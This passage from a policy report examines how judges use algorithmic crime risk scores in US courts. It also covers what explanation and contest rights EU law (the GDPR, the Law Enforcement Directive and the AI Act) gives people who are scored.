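Showing judges the score did not improve outcomes in Dane County. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. Police rearrested 28 per cent of people when the judge had the score and 27 per cent when the judge did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They suspect that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in that county,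 and that bail deterred few people from missing court or offending anyway, only about 5 per cent of defendants by their estimate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the judges would have done better by following the tool. They counted a decision as wrong if a judge set cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest without it, or released someone who then missed court or was arrested. Judges were wrong equally often with and without the score. The tool alone would have done worse, mainly by setting bail for more people who didn't need it. In Dane County, then, the judges seem to have improved on the tool by being more lenient.

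The Utah overrides are harder to interpret. Where judges had the score, about 15 per cent of the people given cash bail against its recommendation were rearrested within two years, compared with 12 per cent of those released in line with it. The judges may have spotted something in the police statement, or bail may have done harm, for instance by keeping people in jail long enough to lose a job. Combining the paper's figures gives an overall rearrest rate of roughly 16 per cent without the score and 17 per cent with it, which again could be chance. Imai and colleagues concluded that whether judges decided better with the PSA depends on how serious one considers each kind of mistake. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the more often the judges who saw the score did better.

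### Kentucky's recommendations

In 2011, a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson studied its effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), comparing trends before and after the law in records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose a little.

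Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the prediction from the effect of the advice. Kentucky judges were already receiving risk levels when, in June 2011, they began to also receive a recommendation against money bail, but only for people with low or moderate scores. Albright compared those people with high scorers before and after the change, and also looked closely at people just either side of the cut-off. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent, or 10 to 15 percentage points. This implies an increase from perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of eligible cases to 30 to 45 per cent, so judges still set money bail in most cases where the state advised against it.

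The predictions had stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected the judges' reputations. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested for a violent crime, a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame to the legislature that wrote it.

Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient advice. A judge can therefore treat all her defendants alike while Black defendants still fare worse statewide. A defendant could not detect this pattern from the record of his own hearing.

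### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores into its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to steer low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies away from prison and jail. Judges still decided the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores were just low enough for a recommendation against prison or jail with people who narrowly missed it. The two groups were nearly alike, so any difference in sentence probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

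Fewer than half the people recommended for an alternative to prison or jail received one. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after courts began using the scores, and found that total incarceration for non-violent offences had not changed. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

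Age explains much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more, so age weighs heavily in the tool, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. In the researchers' simulation, if judges had followed the tool fully, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual relative increase was 4 points. The scores may well have been correct, and the judges overrode them because a sentence is also meant to reflect blame. Of all the studies, this one offers the best evidence that human discretion protects some defendants.

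Judges also used this discretion unequally by race. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate one. In the courts that relied most on the scores, disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Discretion therefore helped young defendants with high scores, but many older defendants with low scores would have fared better if judges had followed the tool.

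A later study of Virginia was more favourable to the tool. Yi-Jen Ho examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14 per cent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with nearly 26 per cent if the judge jailed them anyway. Judges also rejected the recommended alternative more often for Black defendants, who missed out on probation 6 per cent more often than similar white defendants and received jail terms averaging a month longer.

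The comparison can't establish Ho's conclusion that following the tool reduces reoffending, because judges chose whom to jail. They may have picked people who were riskier than their scores suggested, in which case the overrides were partly corrections. Stevenson and Doleac's results slightly favour this reading. They found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so jail is unlikely to have made the jailed group reoffend more. The racial gap is more troubling, because it's hard to think of legitimate information that would have led judges to reject the same recommendation more often for similar Black defendants.

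### Would a judge notice a wrong score?

All these studies measured how often judges disagreed with a recommendation, but none checked which scores contained a false entry and what the judge then did. The closest evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, the older tables that convert an offence and a criminal record into a recommended sentence. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose study Albright summarises, used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. On average, recommendations that were mistakenly high or low affected the sentences judges imposed. The judges had the authority to ignore the recommendation and often had the information to recalculate it, but they corrected only part of the error.

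In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found that among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, judges released 58 per cent without payment when they had no score and 45 per cent when they did. If staff wrongly gave a defendant a 5, and the judge reacted as judges usually did to a correct one, the defendant would, on a rough estimate, have about a one in eight chance of facing cash bail because of the mistake. A judge might well discount a 5 that didn't fit a clean record, so the true figure could be lower.

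Whether the judge spots the mistake depends largely on who else is at the hearing. The PSA report lists the answers to all nine questions and the events behind them, so she can see that staff counted a missed hearing. The report doesn't show that Mr Pruitt was in jail that day, and she would have no reason to ask. In Dane County the prosecutor and defence lawyer received the report whenever the judge did, so Mr Pruitt's lawyer could have pointed out the mistake. Under Utah's system the defence could have raised it only at a later hearing, perhaps after Mr Pruitt had spent some days in jail.

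Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges have information that tools lack, such as a defendant's remorse, but can also be swayed by fatigue or by how someone behaves in court. None of this helps much with a false entry, which takes a document or a witness to disprove. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends may free Mr Pruitt without learning that his score was wrong.

Albright's explanation for Kentucky, that agreeing with a recommendation protects a judge from blame, suggests that judges may also hesitate to reject harsh recommendations. A judge who releases someone despite a high score will look careless if that person is rearrested, but nobody is likely to hear about someone she jailed unnecessarily. This is an inference from evidence about lenient recommendations, and judges in Dane County rejected harsh ones about half the time. The pressure is probably stronger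 on elected judges and after violent arrests.

### The argument over a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considered several possible justifications, including accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the quality of the state's reasoning about each person. He found that none of them supports a general right, because human decisions often have the same defects as machine decisions. He proposed instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. When a tool is calibrated, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk go on to reoffend or miss court.

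Some of the evidence supports Huq. A Utah defendant already gets a human decision, but it is made on paper by someone who has never heard from the defendant and is usually harsher than the tool. Judges may not be exercising very individual judgment either. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Dhami and Ayton showed in 2001 that simple decision trees using a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. The Dane County trial seems to count against Huq, since the judges there made fewer mistakes than the tool would have. But he could fairly answer that a right to a good machine decision should exclude tools like that one, which barely separate high-risk from low-risk people.

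His proposal does not cover individual errors, because calibration is measured across groups. A tool can be perfectly calibrated across 10,000 defendants while Mr Pruitt's score is wrong because of one entry, and testing the tool would never reveal the error. Mr Pruitt would need a separate right to correct the data, and someone with the power to act on the correction.

Other scholars defend human judgment on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that a judge should be someone who could, in principle, be judged in turn. A machine doesn't bear that risk, however well it predicts. On this view, a defendant loses something when software decides, even if the software would have released him. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds the more practical reason that a person can override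 a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. That is a good reason to have a judge, provided the judge learns of the error.

Ben Green criticizes human oversight from the opposite side to Huq. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. He also thinks the promise of oversight does harm by letting agencies adopt flawed tools and then blame the officials who use them. He would require agencies to justify a tool, and to show that human oversight of it works, before using it. The field studies partly support him, since giving judges scores hasn't produced a reliable improvement anywhere. They fit less well with his pessimism about people, given the leniency Virginia's judges showed young defendants.

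In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focus on whether the affected person can challenge the decision. This is the most useful of these approaches for Mr Pruitt, since his side has to supply the proof that he was in jail. It does little for a Black defendant in Kentucky whose judge tends to ignore lenient advice, because he has no error to point to. He would need statistics on how judges across the state treat people with his score.

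Making judges give reasons when they depart from a score, as New York's parole board must, could reduce wrongful overrides. Ho similarly suggests that judges pause and reconsider before they deviate. That would probably have helped many people with low scores in Utah and Virginia. But if judges have to explain only their departures, following the score becomes easier, and a defendant with a wrongly high score needs the judge to depart from it.

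## What explanation must a person be given?

Under the GDPR, a person who faces an automated decision can demand an explanation of how the controller used their data to reach it. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in February 2025, after legal scholars had argued over the question since 2017. The ruling doesn't settle what police, prisons and criminal courts must explain, because they come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which has no matching clause. A defendant or prisoner in the EU can usually obtain a risk score and the data behind it, but has a weaker claim to learn how the data produced the score. Without that explanation, it is hard to persuade a judge that the score is wrong.

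### The dispute over a right to explanation

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data. Article 13 applies when it collects the data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when the person asks. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, all three articles require it to say so and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for the person. It normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15, or up to three months if the request is complex.

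These articles don't contain the word "explanation", but under recital 71 a person should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Like the Directive's recital 38, recital 71 creates no rights by itself. In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nevertheless predicted that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in a 2017 article in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR required only the general kind. Organisations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they collect the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. They reasoned that Article 15 should have the same meaning because it uses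 the same words. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It must also help that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision, which a general description of the system often won't do. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same result for the same data, a complete account of the system explains the decision to anyone who has the person's data.

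Selbst and Powles are clearly right about a tool like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Anyone with the table of points and Mr Pruitt's record can work out why staff placed him in band 4. An organisation that uses a secret formula combining dozens of answers would rarely give a complete account of the system, so it matters much more which side is right. If the GDPR required only a general explanation, the organisation would need only to tell everyone that it considers criminal record, employment and attitudes. The timing argument for that reading was fairly weak, because a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, but the argument from the drafting history was harder to rebut.

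### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK complained to the Austrian data-protection regulator, and an Austrian court eventually held that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least by failing to properly justify withholding it.

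That decision was final, but it did not settle what the agency had to hand over. When CK tried to enforce it, the enforcing court referred that question to the Court of Justice. The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

The wording of Article 15 did not settle the question, because "meaningful information" differs slightly in meaning between the GDPR's language versions, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. The clause's purpose was more helpful, because Article 22 lets a person express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they can't do either effectively without an explanation of the decision.

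A controller must therefore describe its processing so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a generic leaflet, which would describe the system and not the person's own result. A complex formula or an account of every computing step isn't enough either, because it can be accurate and still leave the person unable to tell what counted against them. According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU requires an explanation suited to the individual case, which lets the person check that the data were accurate and that the controller processed them lawfully. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

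This is close to what Selbst and Powles argued, and the Court gave much the same reason as they did. But Wachter and her colleagues had warned that any such right would be narrow because it would apply only to solely automated decisions, and the ruling leaves that limit in place. If an official makes a real decision, the controller doesn't owe this explanation unless the score itself counts as the decision under *SCHUFA*.

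Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would endanger a trade secret. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, identifies the provision as section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that wants to keep information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see.

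The Court gave little guidance on how to do the weighing. A restriction on access must be necessary and proportionate, and the person must still receive some information. A regulator would probably treat different kinds of information differently. An account of how CK's own data affected her result reveals little about the agency's product, whereas the full formula reveals nearly everything. This distinction works less well for simple tools, such as those that add up points, because someone who collected a few dozen individual explanations could reconstruct most of the weights. A vendor could reasonably object on that ground, but a formula that simple may not deserve much protection.

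*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* describes the ruling as a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to information that an agency considers secret. The regulator can check the weights for mistakes, but the person being scored, who has the strongest reason to find one, may never see the weights. In criminal cases, this arrangement must be compatible with the defendant's right to a fair hearing. American courts have dealt with vendors' secrecy mainly through the rules on what the defence may see.

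### What the Law Enforcement Directive leaves out

| What the person can obtain | GDPR, Articles 12 to 15 | Directive, Articles 12 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Their data and any available information on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Purposes, recipients and storage period | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the controller makes solely automated decisions | Yes | Not listed |
| The logic involved and likely consequences | Yes, for those decisions | Not listed |
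| An explanation of the decision | Article 15, read with recital 71 | Recital 38 only |
| Time limit for an answer | One month, or three if complex | "Without undue delay" |

A prediction about a person is also that person's data, so under the Directive Mr Pruitt could ask for the entry about the missed hearing and for his risk band, subject to the rules on court files. If the weights were public, as the PSA's are, he could then work out by hand how the entry affected his band. If they were secret, he could prove that the entry was false but not that it had raised his band, and a judge might reasonably wonder whether the correction made any difference.

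The authorities can also withhold the data, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect other people. The person can then ask the data-protection regulator to check the data on their behalf. In a 2023 case about Belgian police records, the Court of Justice held that the person must be able to challenge the result of that check in court.

Sajfert and Quintel (2019), in *Data Protection Directive (EU) 2016/680 for Police and Criminal Justice Authorities*, explain that legislators designed the Directive's chapter on individual rights for the needs of law enforcement, so it differs greatly from the GDPR's. They acknowledge that some may see it as weakening protection. But the Directive sets minimum standards, so a member state could give defendants the GDPR's right to information about the logic behind automated decisions without waiting for the EU to act.

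A court may find it hard to read such a right into the Directive as it stands. The EU adopted both laws on the same day but put the clause on logic only in the GDPR. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* is also difficult to apply to the Directive, because the Court inferred the right to an explanation partly from the rights to express a view and contest the decision, which are in the GDPR's Article 22 but only in the Directive's recital 38.

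A defendant's better argument is probably that a law authorising automated decisions must contain appropriate safeguards, and that the right to an effective remedy is of little use to people who can't tell what to challenge. A 2022 Court of Justice ruling on air passenger records supports this. Police in the EU compare these records with preset criteria to select people for closer checks. The Court held that a person must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. It added that the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the person unless state security is at stake. The case concerned a different directive, so a defendant could use it only by analogy, but it also involved police and automated predictions about individuals.

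A person may have no clear right to a full explanation when a decision involves both laws. Suppose a housing office automatically refuses anyone whom the probation service has placed in its top risk band. The housing office comes under the GDPR and would owe the applicant an explanation, but it knows only the band. The probation service knows how it calculated the band but comes under the Directive, so it is unclear whether it would have to explain the calculation. The Court of Justice was concerned about the same gap in *SCHUFA*, though here it arises between two public bodies.

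The right to an explanation can also depend on the type of offence. Sajfert and Quintel expected most member states to apply the Directive only to classic criminal offences, and the GDPR to minor ones. In such a state, someone accused of a minor offence could have a stronger claim to an explanation than someone accused of robbery.

Access requests are also slow. A judge often decides on bail within a day or two of the arrest, so even the GDPR's one-month limit would be too long. Under either law, an access request is more useful to a prisoner preparing for a parole hearing than to someone awaiting a bail decision. The person awaiting bail depends on the prosecutor or the court to provide the score and its basis at the hearing.

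The UK's rules on solely automated decisions entitle a person to information but do not specify how detailed it has to be. UK courts need not follow *Dun & Bradstreet*, so they could require less detail than that judgment does.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses, contains its own right to an explanation in Article 86. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision need not be solely automated, so a person can use the right even when an official exercised real judgement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk systems covered include some of the tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending.

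The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If Article 86 covered Mr Pruitt's score, he might learn that the judge had ordered him to report to the police mainly because of his band, and had given little weight to his job. He would then know how the judge used the score, which is one of the five things he could contest. He might not learn how many points the missed hearing had added. Many judges must already explain their decisions, though they may not mention the score, so Article 86 adds most where officials don't already give reasons, for instance when a prison assigns someone to a security level.

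Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, the body that uses the system, and covers decisions "taken by the deployer". That wording suits a prison service that scores its own prisoners and acts on the scores, but it fits poorly when a probation service runs the tool and a judge reads the result in a report. Read literally, Article 86 may not cover the judge's decision, because the deployer is the probation service and the judge may not be one. A court could avoid this by treating a judge who relies on the output as a user of the system, and the purpose of the article would favour that reading.

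EU or national law can also create exceptions to Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The second limit matters less to defendants and prisoners, because the Directive gives them so little. A person must also know that a score exists before asking about it. The Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but for law enforcement it applies the Directive's information duties instead, and these don't mention scores. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed some of its deadlines, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*, so a person probably can't rely on Article 86 yet.

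### One high score, explained three ways

An authority can satisfy a duty to explain in very different ways, and some explanations are of little use to a person who wants to contest a score. Suppose that Mr Pruitt, who missed a hearing fourteen months ago while in jail, also missed one five months ago because he overslept. Staff have counted both, so he gets four points for two recent failures to appear and one for his old conviction. The total of five puts him in band 5 of 6, which his local court calls "high". He might receive any of the following explanations.

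A general description:

> We use a tool that estimates how likely a person is to miss court. It uses pending charges, earlier convictions and missed hearings, and recent missed hearings count most. Your result is high. The judge will consider it together with other information.

The points from each factor:

> You had no pending charge, which adds 0 points. You have an earlier conviction, which adds 1 point. You missed two hearings in the past two years, fourteen and five months ago, which adds 4 points. You have no older missed hearings, which adds 0 points. Your total is 5, and totals of 5 and 6 fall in band 5.

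The smallest change that would lower the band:

> If our records had shown one missed hearing in the past two years instead of two, you would have been in band 4.

| What he might contest | General description | Points from each factor | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | No help | He can check every entry | He can check the entry it mentions |
| Arithmetic | No help | He can redo the sum | No help |
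| Weights | No help | He can see them but not test them | He sees the effect of one |
| Validity for people like him | Only if it names the group used for testing | No help | No help |
| The official's use of the score | He learns what the tool is for | He can show that one kind of event produced most of the total | He can show how close he was to a lower band |

The points list is the most useful to Mr Pruitt. He can see the hearing from fourteen months ago, recall that he was in jail that day, and work out that without that hearing he would have three points and be in band 4. For a tool this simple, the list is almost the same as the formula. The Court of Justice objected to formulas because people can't understand them, but a sum with four terms is easy to understand, so a points list would very likely meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. The general description would not, because Mr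 Pruitt could not tell from it which of his data had counted.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision by stating the smallest change in a person's data that would have altered it. An organisation can do this without revealing its formula, so it would often satisfy both the person and a vendor that wants secrecy. The three researchers also thought it would help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to do differently.

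But more than one small change would usually have lowered the band, and the organisation chooses which to mention. Mr Pruitt would also have been in band 4 without his old conviction, or if the earlier missed hearing had been ten months older. Both statements are true, but neither would prompt him to check the jail's log. An organisation that wanted to avoid complaints could choose a fact that nobody disputes. A rule requiring the organisation to list several changes, including at least one for each factor that could lower the band, would largely prevent this.

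An explanation may help a person question the rules even if it points to something they can't change. If a 20-year-old prisoner learned that he would have received a low risk score at 45, he couldn't change his age, but his lawyer could ask whether the law should allow age to count so heavily.

None of these explanations helps much in challenging a tool's validity. A person who thinks a tool predicts badly for women, or for people from one county, needs its error rates for that group. To show that a weight is wrong, the person would need other people's records. Access rights don't normally cover either, because neither is the person's own data.

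### What the data omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, which would also reword Article 22, would make it easier for organisations to refuse access requests under the GDPR. They can already refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed treating very broad requests as excessive and making it easier for organisations to prove that a request is excessive.

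René Mahieu criticised the proposal in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025). He found the new test ambiguous, because it could mean only that people must not abuse the right of access, or that using the right for any other purpose is an abuse. The broader meaning would contradict the Court of Justice, which has held that a controller must give access whatever the person's reason for asking. He also pointed out that a person who doesn't yet know what an organisation holds can hardly make a precise request.

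People often use access requests in other disputes. Uber drivers have used them to contest the company's labour practices, and women in Slovakia who said that medical staff had sterilised them against their will sought their medical files as proof. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the omnibus would weaken the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). EDRi (2026) objected that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for a request by claiming abuse. A defendant or prisoner who asks about a risk score nearly always has another purpose, getting out of custody, so the broader meaning of abuse would be a serious problem if the EU later copied it into the Directive.

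The EU's data-protection authorities wanted the test to depend on whether the person had an abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The member states moved in that direction. Their draft of June 22, 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let an organisation refuse a request if it demonstrated "an abusive intention". Examples in the recitals include a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit and one who exercises a right "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Read sensibly, the second example covers someone who floods a court with requests to delay a trial, but not someone looking for a mistake in the evidence. But the draft does not define the wording, and an authority could stretch it to avoid an awkward request.

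The June draft would also excuse some organisations from informing people when they collect their data, if the relationship is simple and the risk low, as between a craftsman and his clients. The exemption would not apply to organisations that take automated decisions or handle data about criminal convictions, or to relations with public authorities, so it would not affect anyone contesting a risk score. The position that member states agreed in October would still make it easier for organisations to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but Cornelißen notes that the Council's announcement did not make clear how much easier.

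The omnibus would strengthen trade secret protection in a different law, the Data Act, which lets people obtain the data that their connected products generate. Governments disagreed over Article 4(8) of that act, which lets companies refuse to share such data in some cases. The Commission proposed also letting companies refuse when a trade secret might reach a country that protects it poorly. The Council of the EU's draft doesn't amend Article 15 of the GDPR, so a credit agency would still have to submit its secrets to a regulator or court, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

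Parliament could still change all of this, but its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants a "genuine deregulation agenda" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

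## Which crime risk scores does the EU's AI Act ban or regulate?

The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or on their personality traits. It does not ban the scores that judges, probation officers and prisons use for people already charged or convicted. The Act classifies those tools as high-risk, so authorities may use them if they meet certain duties. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties don't start until December 2027, and many tools already in use have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, the Act gives a defendant or prisoner little help in contesting a score.

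### What the ban covers

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies to providers, which develop or supply a system, and to the bodies that use it. A system is banned only if it meets every condition in the article. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

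The Act's ban and high-risk duties apply to a risk score only if an AI system produces it. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate an output such as a prediction. A table of points that a clerk adds up by hand is not an AI system, so the Public Safety Assessment would probably fall outside the Act if staff scored it on paper. Software that applies a fixed statistical formula is a harder case. Many reoffending tools use logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating probabilities, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude certain uses of it, along with some other long-established methods. A vendor of a simple tool could therefore argue that neither the ban nor the high-risk duties apply to it. But the Commission's guidelines on the ban mention OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that also uses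 a regression formula, as an example of crime prediction.

For the ban to apply, the system must also assess a natural person, meaning a human being. The ban does not cover software that predicts burglaries street by street or software that looks for tax fraud by companies. But if police software adds a neighbourhood's crime rate to a resident's profile, it is assessing that resident.

The ban applies only to scores that predict a criminal offence. Petty traffic offences usually don't count, although a state can't avoid the ban just by labelling an offence administrative. If Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, lived in the EU, the ban would not cover his risk band for failure to appear unless missing court was a crime there. It could cover his risk band for new arrest, because arrest is used as a proxy for an offence.

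The last condition is that the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the same as in data-protection law. Recital 42 of the Act lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car among its examples of characteristics. "Solely" describes the basis of the prediction here, whereas in data-protection law it describes how an authority reaches a decision. So if a system uses only nationality and address, having an official review the result doesn't make it lawful.

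The European Commission thinks the ban would probably cover, for example, a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It thinks the same of a tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating, after which police register and monitor them.

### The exception for human assessments

The ban does not apply when a system supports "the human assessment of the involvement of a person in a criminal activity", provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Suppose detectives suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the two discussed buying guns in dark-web chat groups. The detectives may use software that combines local crime predictions with the movements of the suspects' cars, because their suspicion came from facts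 about these two people.

The European Commission also places court and prison tools outside the ban. In one of its examples, a judge deciding on pre-trial detention uses a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. In another, staff deciding on a prisoner's early release use an AI profile only to support their assessment of his past offences and his behaviour since.

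The wording of the exception fits these examples badly. Investigators try to establish whether someone was involved in a crime, but a parole board already knows that the prisoner was involved and wants to predict whether he will reoffend. The Commission resolves this by treating the conviction itself as the verifiable fact that the exception requires. Its conclusion is probably still right, because the Act elsewhere lists tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, and legislators are unlikely to have regulated tools they meant to ban.

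On this reading, whether the ban applies can depend more on a person's legal status than on the formula. If police ran the judge's tool on people with no criminal record and no link to any offence, the scores would be based almost entirely on age, income and employment, and the police would probably break the ban. Mr Pruitt's arrest for shoplifting would normally supply the facts needed to avoid the ban, if police had real grounds for it.

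### Sorting four systems

A system that isn't banned can still be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes law enforcement and the administration of justice. The table shows how the rules apply to four kinds of system, with two entries for the research tool.

| System | Banned? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Police list of likely offenders, drawn up from traits or acquaintances | Yes | Not applicable |
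| Reoffending score at sentencing | No | Yes |
| Prison leave score | No | Yes |
| Research tool that picks law and precedents from the facts of a case | No | Yes |
| Ordinary case-law search engine | No | No |

A police list that ranks people by their recorded offences is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page of examples describes software that searches for suspects after a child goes missing, using the sex offenders' register, the movements of people on it and the types of children they abused before. The Commission treats this as high-risk but lawful. In that example, however, police are already investigating a specific case. A standing list of likely burglars based on old convictions is not tied to a specific investigation, and the guidelines leave cases like this to individual assessment.

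The same page lists reoffending tools used by criminal courts, probation officers and prisons as high-risk. One example, a prison tool that uses criminal record, violence in custody or socio-economic data, is similar to Catalonia's RisCanvi. Providers can normally avoid the high-risk rules if a system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. The exemption does cover software that only flags blank fields or mismatched dates in a probation officer's risk form. Such a check could have caught Mr Pruitt's missed hearing if the form had also recorded the dates he spent in jail.

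According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, a judge's research tool is high-risk if it reads the facts of a case and suggests which laws and precedents apply, because it then assists with the judge's core task. A search by keyword or area of law is not high-risk. The boundary is less clear for a search engine that accepts ordinary sentences, because a judge could paste in a summary of the facts. The Commission exempts such an engine if it only finds and summarises published decisions.

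These classifications could still change. The Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation, and courts don't have to follow its view.

### Duties that could help someone contest a score

Most duties on high-risk systems concern engineering and paperwork. Five could help a person contest a score, though they vary in usefulness.

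**Human oversight.** The body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission adds that they should understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and ensure that any prediction of crime rests on verifiable facts. A prisoner could use this duty to challenge a decision on prison leave if the officer responsible wasn't allowed to depart from the score.

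The system must automatically log events while it runs, and the body using it must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A log might show when staff produced Mr Pruitt's score and whether they ran it again after a correction. The Act gives him no right to see the log, so he would need a court order or another legal route. Six months is also too short for a prisoner who first learns of a score years later, at a parole hearing.

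Police, probation and prisons need only meet the Directive's weaker duties to inform people. A court that ran its own tool would arguably have to tell the defendant it was using one, because judging a case is not obviously law enforcement.

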